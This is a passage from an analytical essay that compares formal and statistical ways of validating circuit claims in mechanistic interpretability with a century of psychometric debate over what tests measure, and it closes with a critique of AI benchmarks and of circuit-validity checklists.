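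The theorem doesn't mention the mechanism, and it would be the same if the researchers had simply run every sequence. The evidence that they understand the mechanism is that a proof much shorter than running every sequence still gives a good bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a general way to judge an explanation, using the tightness of the bound to measure accuracy and the shortness of the proof to measure simplicity. A short proof with a tight bound is hard to explain unless the researchers have found real structure. A long proof is weaker evidence that they haven't, since there may be a shorter one that nobody has thought of.

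Gross and colleagues describe a proof of this kind as a "pessimal ablation", because it gives the unexplained parts of the model the values that would do the most harm. This avoids choosing between zeros, means and resampled activations, but many small errors can add up to a large worst-case error. A hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but their worst possible sum is 100. When the researchers separately approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores in a one-layer model, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound was useless.

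### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this project, concluded that proofs are the wrong long-term goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour. Proving that there is no hidden pattern is often extremely hard. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that estimate.

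ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives a best estimate by assuming there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. For the models that find the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. But an estimate can be too high or too low, and a newly discovered pattern can overturn it.

ARC compares such explanations by measuring, in bits, how much surprise remains. Its example is an eight-input network of logic gates that always outputs "true".

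1. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given "true" or "false", so the result is worth 256 bits of surprise.
2. Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs "true" on three quarters of random inputs, so each result now costs log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107 bits.
3. Noticing that the bottom half of the network is the exact negation of the top half brings the cost of the explanation to 23 bits. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

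The last explanation is also a proof, but the method doesn't require explanations to be proofs. Even a lookup table would count as an explanation if nothing had a lower total.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at predicting a network's outputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes the underlying conjecture that an algorithm that uses a network's structure should be able to estimate anything sampling can, at least as well. *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation given to the algorithm to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, unlike a circuit that someone can draw. Progress has been difficult even on tiny networks. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small models, the researchers said that matching sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 parameters,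 would be a major breakthrough.

### Stability when the dataset changes

All of these results take the model or the circuit as fixed. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead ask whether researchers would have found the same circuit with a slightly different dataset. Their method works with any circuit-finding algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability p.
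2. Run the algorithm on what is left, and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Keep a component if the evidence shows, with high confidence, that its chance of selection is above a threshold τ. Reject it if its chance of being left out is above τ. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most r edits, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one example:

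r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

An edit can affect a run only if the edited example is not deleted. The deletions remove all r edited examples with probability pʳ, so the edits can change a component's chance of selection by at most 1 − pʳ. If that chance was above τ before the edits, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

For image models, Anani and colleagues used 50 images per class, with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. For GPT-2 small, they used 100 prompts and reached radii from 8 to 59. The radius of 59 required p = 0.99, so a run contained one prompt on average, and about 37% of random deletions would leave none. The edits are therefore harmless mainly because most runs don't include them.

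The paper states that the certified circuit remains unchanged under these edits, but it proves only that a majority of runs would still select each certified component. With p = 0.6, one edit could lower a component's chance of selection from 0.96 to 0.56. That is still a majority, but it is below the threshold of 0.95, so repeating the whole procedure on the edited dataset would drop the component. A component on which the method had abstained could also rise above the threshold and join the circuit.

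Stability is also no evidence that a circuit is right, since an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same components would be perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues therefore tested the circuits separately. On the image dataset ImageNet, the best certified circuits for a ResNet-101 model used 34% of the channels and were 95% accurate, while the ordinary circuits used 70% and were 83% accurate. For IOI in GPT-2 small, both kinds were 100% accurate, but the certified circuit used 13% of the edges and the ordinary one used 30%. Voting alone doesn't explain the gains on images, because circuits that kept every component selected by a simple majority of runs were less accurate than the certified ones.

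The image results are weaker evidence than they look from the percentages. The full model was only 78% accurate on the same images, so a circuit with 95% accuracy doesn't reproduce its behaviour. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%.

### The theorems side by side

The table includes Somani's quote-closing theorem for comparison.

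| Theorem | Object | Inputs | Output read | Standard of sameness | Ablation | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani, equivalence | A circuit built into a modified model | 1,280 listed prompts | The choice between two quotation marks | Same choice as a reference program | Zero | Whether the original model works this way |
| Hadad and colleagues, input regions | A circuit in a small image network | Every image within ε of the chosen ones | The correct class's logit | Within δ of the full model | Zero | Whether the circuit and the model choose the same class |
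| Hadad and colleagues, ablations | A circuit in a small image network | The chosen images only | The correct class's logit | Within δ of the full model | All activations reachable within ε of the same image | What happens when an ablation removes more information |
| Gross and colleagues | A whole one-layer transformer | All 16.8 million sequences, equally weighted | The top token | Right on at least a share b of sequences | None in the theorem; worst-case values in the proof | How the model finds the answer, and where it fails |
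| Anani and colleagues | The majority vote on each certified component | Every dataset within r edits of the original | Whatever the circuit-finding algorithm uses | Same majority vote, with 99.9% confidence | Whatever the circuit-finding algorithm uses | Whether the circuit is faithful to the model |

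## How psychologists argued over what their tests measure

A theorem about a circuit holds for one exact specification, but people tend to read it as a statement about a mechanism. Psychologists have faced a similar problem for about a century. An intelligence test is an exact procedure, with a list of questions and a rule for scoring the answers, but it is named after something nobody observes directly. Psychologists call the attribute a test is meant to measure its construct, and the procedure that stands in for it the operationalization.

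### One concept for every procedure

The simplest way to close the gap is to define the attribute by the procedure used to measure it. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed this for science in general. On his view, now known as operationalism, a concept is just the set of operations scientists use to measure it. Length measured with a rod and length measured by timing a beam of light are then two concepts, and strictly they should have two names.

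The US Army tested its recruits during the First World War, and many Americans were alarmed to learn that the recruits' average "mental age" was about fourteen. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring answered in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test". He described it as a single capacity that stops growing in adolescence, much as height does. Army surgeons whose skill nobody doubted had scored low. Boring offered the definition only as a starting point for further observation. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and from this he inferred a common factor behind many separate abilities.

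In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned against thinking of an intelligence test as a kind of ruler. He argued that people have learned to isolate length and weight in anything, whether soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules, but have not learned to isolate intelligence.

Operationalism has the advantage that anyone can repeat a procedure and check the result, but it leaves no way to say that a test measures its attribute badly. When some people complained that intelligence tests penalised slow but accurate workers, Boring replied that intelligence is like power in physics, the work done in a given time, so slow workers have less of it. If the tests had allowed unlimited time, the same kind of definition would have favoured the slow workers.

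Another objection is that every change of procedure produces a new concept. If a psychologist drops one question, or reads the questions aloud instead of printing them, the operations have changed. Strictly, nothing learned with the old test applies to the new one, and it makes no sense to ask which measures intelligence better. Boring avoided this by writing about "the tests" in the plural, but then the common factor defines intelligence rather than any single procedure.

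Operationalists could reply that two tests count as one if they predict the same things. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, accepted this only for tests that correlate so closely that neither has any reliable variation of its own. They also pointed out that scientists usually mean more by a term than the operation used to measure it. Someone who measures an animal's hunger by the hours since its last meal may be interested in its bodily need for food, which also depends on how much energy it has used. Physicists use the term "temperature" for both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although they measure the two in entirely different ways.

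### Constructs fixed by a network of laws

Psychologists can check a test for selecting engineers against the later careers of the people who took it. They have no such criterion for an anxiety test, because any available standard, such as a psychiatrist's rating, is as open to doubt as the test. Cronbach and Meehl introduced construct validity for cases like this, defined as the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test as a measure of a construct such as anxiety.

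On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the system of laws in which it occurs. These laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observable quantities, or constructs with each other. Some of the laws must involve something observable, because otherwise no prediction from the network could be shown to be wrong.

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating doesn't need to interpret the scores any further. But suppose someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety. It might measure academic ambition instead, in which case threatening the students' money should give a different result.

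| Comparison | Correlation with X |
|---|---|
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| An existing anxiety scale | 0.68 |
| Social class, career aims and values | Negligible |

The negligible correlations matter as much as the others because they make ambition an unlikely explanation. It is reasonable to be confident in X if the current theory of anxiety can explain the correlations in the first three rows and does not predict any in the last row.

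A network also lets a measure become more trustworthy than the standard people first judged it by. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt, but they now trust the thermometer over their skin. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would look for what had misled the teachers or held the child back.

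Cronbach and Meehl doubted that one number could express construct validity, but they showed how correlations can set limits on it. Suppose that creativity, by definition, does not depend on knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity, and at most 84% can reflect it. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, squaring 0.60 gives a tentative lower limit of 36% for the share that reflects creativity.

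The network account has trouble with failed predictions. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible reasons for one: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. A researcher who wants to keep the test can always blame the theory or the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl answer that anyone who changes the test or the theory must check the change against new data, and that nobody can maintain a claim through repeated failures.

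They also concede that psychology's networks are vague and incomplete, which makes its constructs vague too. Suppose one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. The account therefore works best where researchers already agree on much of the theory, but they often turn to construct validation because they lack such a theory.

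### Several traits by several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a check that needs much less theory. A score depends on the method of measurement as well as on the trait. For example, some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, which raises their scores for every trait it covers. To separate the two influences, researchers have to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

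The table gives invented correlations for anxiety and curiosity, each measured by a questionnaire and by friends' ratings.

| Pair of measures | Shared feature | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety by questionnaire and by friends | Trait | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Curiosity by questionnaire and by friends | Trait | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety and curiosity, both by questionnaire | Method | 0.25 | 0.70 |
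| Anxiety and curiosity, both by friends | Method | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Anxiety by questionnaire, curiosity by friends | Neither | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Curiosity by questionnaire, anxiety by friends | Neither | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements.

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods have a substantial correlation.
2. That correlation is higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.
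3. It is also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits are related to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use.

Meeting the first requirement is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the others is evidence of discriminant validity. The fourth needs at least three traits, since two traits have only one relation between them. The "passes" column meets the other three. In the "fails" column, the two measures of anxiety correlate at 0.25, lower than the 0.28 between two measures with nothing in common. A researcher who saw only the 0.70 correlation might conclude that anxious people are curious, but that correlation probably reflects how people fill in questionnaires.

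Most of the real data that Campbell and Fiske collected looked like the failing column. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. Each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait.

In another study, researchers interviewed people about their fathers, bosses and peers. Attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, which by itself might suggest a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to bosses and peers correlated at 0.76, although peers have no authority. The researchers also measured attitudes to bosses with a checklist, and the results correlated at −0.10 with those from the interviews.

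The best data came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves on 22 traits and were rated on the same traits by teammates and staff. For thirteen of the traits, agreement was clearly better than chance between every two groups of raters. Even in these data, trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (0.48) than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness (0.46).

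Campbell and Fiske cite Bridgman's rule to reject it. They keep the demand for concrete operations but require more than one for each concept, and call this "multiple operationalism". The construct is whatever the independent measures distinctively have in common. Two methods may still agree because they share a bias, and researchers can compare a trait only with the other traits they thought to include. If two methods disagree, one or both may be poor, or the supposed trait may not be a single thing.

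### Validating interpretations

Cronbach and Meehl had written that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick and Michael Kane made this idea central. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) starts validation by stating the argument that leads from people's answers to the claims somebody makes about them. Suppose a college uses a mathematics test to decide who takes a remedial course. Its argument might have three steps.

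1. A student who scores 12 out of 40 would score about the same on similar questions.
2. Such a score shows that the student lacks the algebra that the ordinary course requires.
3. Such students do better if they take the remedial course first.

Each step needs its own evidence. Giving the students a second version of the test would support step 1 but provide no evidence about step 3. The college could have an excellent measure of algebra and still be wrong to use it for this purpose, perhaps because the remedial course is badly taught.

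In 1995, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* broadened validity to include the social consequences of using a test and the values implied by how people interpret its scores. The strongest reason for this approach is that the same scores can support one conclusion and not another, so users need to know which conclusion a test is valid for. The approach also makes it harder to defend a doubtful use of a test with evidence that supports only a modest interpretation.

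The obvious drawback is that validity comes to cover almost everything. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word now refers to two incompatible concerns: what scores mean and whether a particular use of them is defensible. Evidence that a test measures arithmetic skill is not enough to decide whether an employer should use it for hiring. Kane's method can accommodate much of this criticism because its argument has separate steps for meaning and use, so a critic can assess each on its own. Messick's single overall judgment makes the two harder to separate.

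### A causal definition

In 2004 Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, offered a much shorter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if

- the attribute exists, and
- variations in the attribute cause variation in the test's outcomes.

A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because changes in temperature make the mercury expand and contract. Correlation alone does not make a measure valid. Among schoolchildren, shoe size is correlated with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a measure of reading ability because reading ability has no effect on it.

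The best argument for this definition is that it separates whether a test measures something from whether anyone has good reason to think it does. Messick (1990) argues in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that new findings can raise or lower a test's existing validity. On that view, a thermometer would become more valid when somebody published a study of it, even though it responded to temperature exactly as before. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, compares this distinction to the one between a true belief and a justified belief, and concludes that Messick is actually defining validation, the process of justifying a claim about a test.

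Defenders of Messick can answer that researchers only ever have evidence to go on, and that the causal definition doesn't provide any. But the definition does suggest looking for evidence in how people arrive at their answers, as Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended. They cite a study that examined how people worked through a navy aptitude test and found that it drew on two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

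Larroulet Philippi raises a harder problem for the causal definition by asking how much of the variation in scores the attribute must cause. If every change in intelligence had to change the score, and nothing else could change it, no intelligence test would meet the definition. A test with a limited number of questions cannot detect every small difference in intelligence, and motivation and mood also affect scores.

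Requiring only that some changes in the attribute cause some changes in the outcome is too weak a standard. If intelligence affects income, and income affects the size of people's houses, then measuring floor area would be a valid way to measure intelligence. Larroulet Philippi argues that no fixed standard between these extremes works either, because what an instrument must do depends on its purpose. Bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too high are fine for tracking weight loss but not for calculating a drug dose.

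This objection changes the causal account without refuting it. Larroulet Philippi assumes that the attribute exists, and argues only that how strong and what kind of causal connection a test needs depends on its purpose. Whether a test meets that requirement is still a fact about the test and the people who take it, regardless of what researchers have found out so far. The condition that the attribute exist is more troublesome in psychology, where researchers still dispute whether general intelligence is a real attribute or just a convenient summary of correlations.

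Much of the dispute therefore comes from using the word "validity" for three questions: whether the attribute produces the scores, how good the evidence for that is, and whether people should act on the scores. Borsboom and colleagues explain the first question most clearly. Cronbach, Meehl, Campbell and Fiske offer ways to gather evidence for the second, and Messick and Kane insist that nobody should ignore the third.

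### Whether practice follows the theory

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is construct validation valid?*, examine how researchers validate questionnaires about well-being. They consider construct validation defensible in principle, as an attempt to make many kinds of evidence about a construct cohere. But they argue that in practice it is "theory avoidant", because researchers concentrate on a narrow set of statistical tests and largely ignore philosophical work on what well-being is.

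A questionnaire about satisfaction with life shows why this matters. Its scores may be stable and correlate with health, income and friends' opinions, but that doesn't settle whether well-being consists in being satisfied. People who have learned to expect very little may be satisfied with lives that most of us would call bad, and philosophers disagree about whether such people are doing well. Even if researchers can't wait for philosophers to agree, they take a side when they choose questions about satisfaction, and further correlations with similar questionnaires won't show whether they chose well.

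In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test measures against a network of theoretical relationships, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Schimmack wants more rigorous quantitative tests, while Alexandrova and Haybron object to relying on statistics alone. These positions are compatible, because a correlation is evidence for or against a measure only if some theory implies what the correlation should be.

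### Fifty-six AI benchmarks

AI researchers have begun to apply these methods to benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions they use to compare models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen are supposed to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 aspects of safety such as bias and refusing harmful requests. The researchers grouped the benchmarks under eleven concepts, mostly by how their creators had described them. They then excluded four that barely separated the better models from the average ones and four whose results depended too much on answer formatting. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

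Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed with one another, but benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed just as well. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, the benchmarks showed convergent validity but not discriminant validity. To check this on individual questions, the researchers took pairs of benchmarks and predicted which questions each model would get right, using either one ability score per model for both benchmarks or a separate score for each. They measured accuracy by how often a right answer received a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Separate scores improved accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points when one benchmark was for reasoning and the other for knowledge, compared with 1.6 points when both were for reasoning.

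The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Benchmarks labelled as measuring the same thing, whether bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, often had correlations with each other that were close to zero or negative.

Method effects were also strong. A benchmark's results for gender bias resembled its own results for racial bias more than they resembled other benchmarks' results for gender bias. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the researchers used a regression to predict how closely two benchmarks would agree. The coefficient was 0.275 for using the same answer and scoring format, and 0.138 for measuring the same concept. When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model graded the benchmark, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

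Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15.

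That result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends on general ability, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning in particular. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on all the capability benchmarks. The bias benchmarks also correlate so weakly with one another that almost any of them would have a low average correlation with the rest. Desai and colleagues caution that a low correlation need not mean that a benchmark is bad, since a concept such as bias may cover several unrelated things.

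To interpret such results, researchers need some idea of how closely two capabilities should be related. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, therefore argues that they should set out a network before they write a benchmark. Freiesleben finds the causal account too demanding for language models, because researchers have mostly traced internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Freiesleben also thinks that Messick's and Kane's approach leaves it unclear what a capability like reasoning is.

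The proposed starting point is a theory of human abilities that places narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, under broad abilities, such as reasoning, and places those under a general factor. On this theory, different abilities should be correlated, so a high correlation between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks is not a fault in itself. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one. It should be easier to test, because psychologists can rarely give the same people dozens of tests, whereas researchers can run the same models on many benchmarks.

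## Applying validity theory to circuit claims

The psychologists' debate suggests that researchers should decide what a circuit claim is about before they try to prove it. The argument has three premises.

1. Whether a circuit claim is true depends on its specification.
2. A proof establishes the claim only as specified.
3. Readers take the claim to be about something broader, such as the mechanism that the trained model uses for a task.
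4. The step from the specified claim to the broader one therefore needs its own defence, ideally one that the researcher writes before seeing the results.

The second premise follows from what a proof is, but it doesn't always leave a gap between a claim's name and what was proved. For example, "a lower bound on accuracy" describes exactly what Gross and colleagues proved about their small models. A gap appears when the claim's name refers to a mechanism. The first and third premises need evidence.

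### How far the conclusion depends on the specification

Most experiments on this question vary one or two choices at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven together for IOI in GPT-2 small: the method for scoring edges, the ablation, the source of the corrupted prompts, the performance measure, the rule for setting the circuit's size, the prompt format and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit.

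A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file with a regulator. The program classified the circuit as lying mainly in early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen specifications gave different statements 73.2% of the time, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. The choice of performance measure had the most influence, but fixing it lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%.

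Much of this variation comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. Size also distorts the finding that the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges, because a 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 10,000-edge one would have an overlap of 0.1%.

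Makou and colleagues' copying circuits had different edges that performed the same function, so Mahale also checked whether the IOI circuits succeeded on the same prompts. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement is unsurprising for the smallest circuits, because their accuracy was 51%, about what guessing between two names would give. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%, and this is better evidence that the specification changes what a circuit does.

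Mahale describes the two most common statements as contradictory. They are if both describe the single mechanism that the model uses for IOI, but both can be true if each describes the circuit that a particular procedure returns. The first premise therefore holds in this case, and "IOI happens in early layers" is neither true nor false until somebody supplies the rest of the specification. The study covers one model and one task, so the percentages may not apply to others.

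### Assumptions that papers leave out

The third premise is about readers, but the available evidence is mostly about authors. Lin and Liu (2026), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the assumptions under which a study's evidence would single out one mechanism. For activation patching they list three:

- The tested components include every causal route to the behaviour.
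- Patching does not activate parallel routes that are normally idle.
- The performance measure captures the behaviour of interest.

Finding a large patching effect doesn't test any of these, since the effect could pass through a route the model does not normally use. Lin and Liu make this point by distinguishing validation from identification.

Lin and Liu first examined ten papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Two people then coded 30 papers and also found none. This second result is weaker evidence despite the larger sample, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, which would not show a section in the body of a paper. Lin and Liu also counted the papers that offer a good score as causal support without stating the assumptions. They got 19 or 26 of the 30, depending on how they resolved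 disagreements between the coders.

| Question | Coders agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could refute the claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a score stand in for the assumptions? | 77% | 0.43 |

Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but a vague coding rule would also lower agreement. They also chose the papers by hand, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. The audit still makes it plausible that authors often leave the step from a score to a claim about mechanism unstated, and readers then have no way to judge how far a conclusion extends.

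To remedy this, they recommend that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. For Somani's quote-closing circuit, one assumption might be that the trained model depends on the attention heads that the programs replaced. Somani's own ablation counts against this, because the model nearly always chose the correct mark without those heads. The theorem still holds, but a claim about the model's mechanism would have to change.

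### Why the timing matters

A theorem is just as true if the researcher tried fifty others first. The order affects what we can infer from it about the mechanism. Suppose a researcher can choose among four domains, three candidate-token sets, four ablations and three standards of sameness, which makes 144 specifications. Suppose also that the circuit has nothing to do with how the model works, and that each specification still has a 2% chance of yielding a provable claim. If those chances were independent, the probability of at least one proof would be

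1 − 0.98¹⁴⁴ ≈ 95%

Readers who see only the successful theorem cannot tell whether the researcher proved the first specification they chose or tried others that failed. Stating the specification in advance removes this doubt, and publishing a full record of the failed attempts, as Somani did, reduces it.

### The Mechanistic Validity framework

The website Mechanistic Validity, last updated in May 2026, offers a checklist for claims that a component carries out some computation in a model. It names no authors and seems to have no accompanying paper. On the site, *The Five Validity Types* takes four types of validity from the methodology of social science experiments and adds a fifth, interpretive validity, for explanations of networks.

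| Type | Question | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the named thing a coherent concept? | A failure condition stated in advance |
| Measurement | Is the instrument trustworthy? | Similar results from repeated runs |
| Internal | Does the component carry out the computation? | Ablating it harms the behaviour |
| External | Does the claim hold beyond the tested conditions? | The same result in another model |
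| Interpretive | Does the evidence support the story about the mechanism? | Tests that rule out other explanations |

Construct validity comes first because nobody can measure something undefined. The framework gives each claim a verdict, from "proposed" to "validated", that depends on which types of validity the evidence covers. It gives no overall score because, according to Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, two circuits with the same score could have very different strengths.

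Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* sets five criteria for the first type.

| Criterion | Requirement | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | Before collecting evidence, name a measure, a threshold and a dataset that could refute the claim | For example, interchange intervention accuracy below 0.10 on new prompts |
| Structural plausibility | The weights fit the role in the label | For a name mover, a copying score above 0.5 |
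| Task specificity | The circuit does worse on a related task | A selectivity ratio above 0.5 is "strong" |
| Minimality | Removing any one component lowers faithfulness | A drop of more than 0.02 |
| Convergent validity | A method of a different kind finds the same components | An overlap of at least 0.5 |

The copying score comes from the weights alone. For each token, it divides the amount by which the head would raise that token's logit after attending to it by the largest amount by which the head would raise any token's, then averages over tokens. The selectivity ratio compares faithfulness F on the circuit's own task and on a related one:

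S = (F_own − F_related) / F_own

For example, Hanna and colleagues selected circuits that scored about 0.85 on their own tasks. The circuit for naming a word's category scored 0.61 on naming a capital's country, so its S is about 0.28, which is moderate under the framework. The capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task, so its S is 0.76. The claim of task specificity is therefore much stronger for the capitals circuit than for the category circuit.

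The website proposes the thresholds itself and gives little data to support them. Barez and colleagues admit the same weakness in their own five-part framework, whose thresholds "may lack theoretical grounding".

The website also applies its rules unevenly. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* page says that a claim can rise above "proposed" only if a failure condition was stated in advance. Yet the *Case Study* of the IOI circuit gives Wang and colleagues an "implicit pass" because their predictions were concrete enough to fail, and rates the claim one tier higher, as "causally suggestive". The website also says that no published paper has reached "validated", but its *Case Study* of modular addition in a toy model awards that verdict "within scope". The checklist is still useful for finding missing evidence, but its verdicts are less dependable because two people who followed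 the written rules could reach different ones.

### Failure conditions stated in advance

According to the website, no known circuit paper has stated a numerical failure condition in advance. Shi and colleagues applied tests with numerical thresholds to six circuits in 2024, but only after other researchers had published those circuits. Somani's study is a clear counterexample to the website's claim because it required a perfect score on new prompts and reported a failure when the quote circuit missed one of 512.

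Several other studies from 2026 set conditions in advance, although most concern something broader than a single circuit. Mahale registered a prediction that statements would differ on more than 20% of pairs. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) archived its thresholds, test sets and the wording of every possible conclusion before collecting the data they applied to. All three of its first-stage tests failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage.

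*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows that a threshold set in advance can still be worthless. McCann set four pass-or-fail tests for an explanation of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. One compared the explanation's weights with the model's, but it could not fail because McCann had built the explanation from those same weights. Two others compared predicted and measured effects of ablation, but they could not fail either, because the prediction method reproduces the measured effects by mathematical identity. Only the fourth could fail, and it did, with a KL divergence 1.74 times the limit of 0.0001 nats. McCann acknowledges all of this. A useful failure condition therefore needs a measure, a threshold, a dataset and some reason to expect that a wrong explanation would fail it.

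### Agreement between methods

Convergent validity requires two methods that do not share their main assumptions. Zero and mean ablation don't qualify, because both intervene on activations and could be wrong in the same way. The website's example pairs activation patching with a method that inspects only weights. If patching finds 26 heads, weight inspection finds 24, and 20 are on both lists, the overlap is 20/30, or 0.67.

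These numbers are invented, yet the website also lists 0.67 for the IOI circuit among its calibration data, as a "project estimate". The IOI case study gives an estimate of 0.61 and says that nobody has reported a systematic comparison. Besides a single number like this, Campbell and Fiske's approach would require researchers to find at least two circuits by both methods and check that the two methods' results for the same circuit agree more than one method's results for different circuits.

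Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba models, which carry a compressed summary of the text forward instead of attending back to earlier tokens. Some units respond strongly to boundary tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang predicted that at least three of four other measures would pick out much the same units as their own measure, with an overlap above 0.4. The overlaps were between 0.07 and 0.15, and chance would give about 0.05. In the larger Mamba-2 model, they also found a second set of heads that barely overlapped with the first, and removing it did at least as much damage. They concluded that a single measure finds a circuit but cannot establish that it is the only one.

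Low agreement between two methods may also mean that one of them gives unstable results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how consistent a single method's results are. They used three tasks and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. In the main test, they made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They then found a circuit on each dataset.

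| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts reworded | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts did more harm than using new ones, which seems odd. This may be because a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so it is less varied. The rows also cover different tasks, because the researchers did not reword the prompts for subject-verb agreement.

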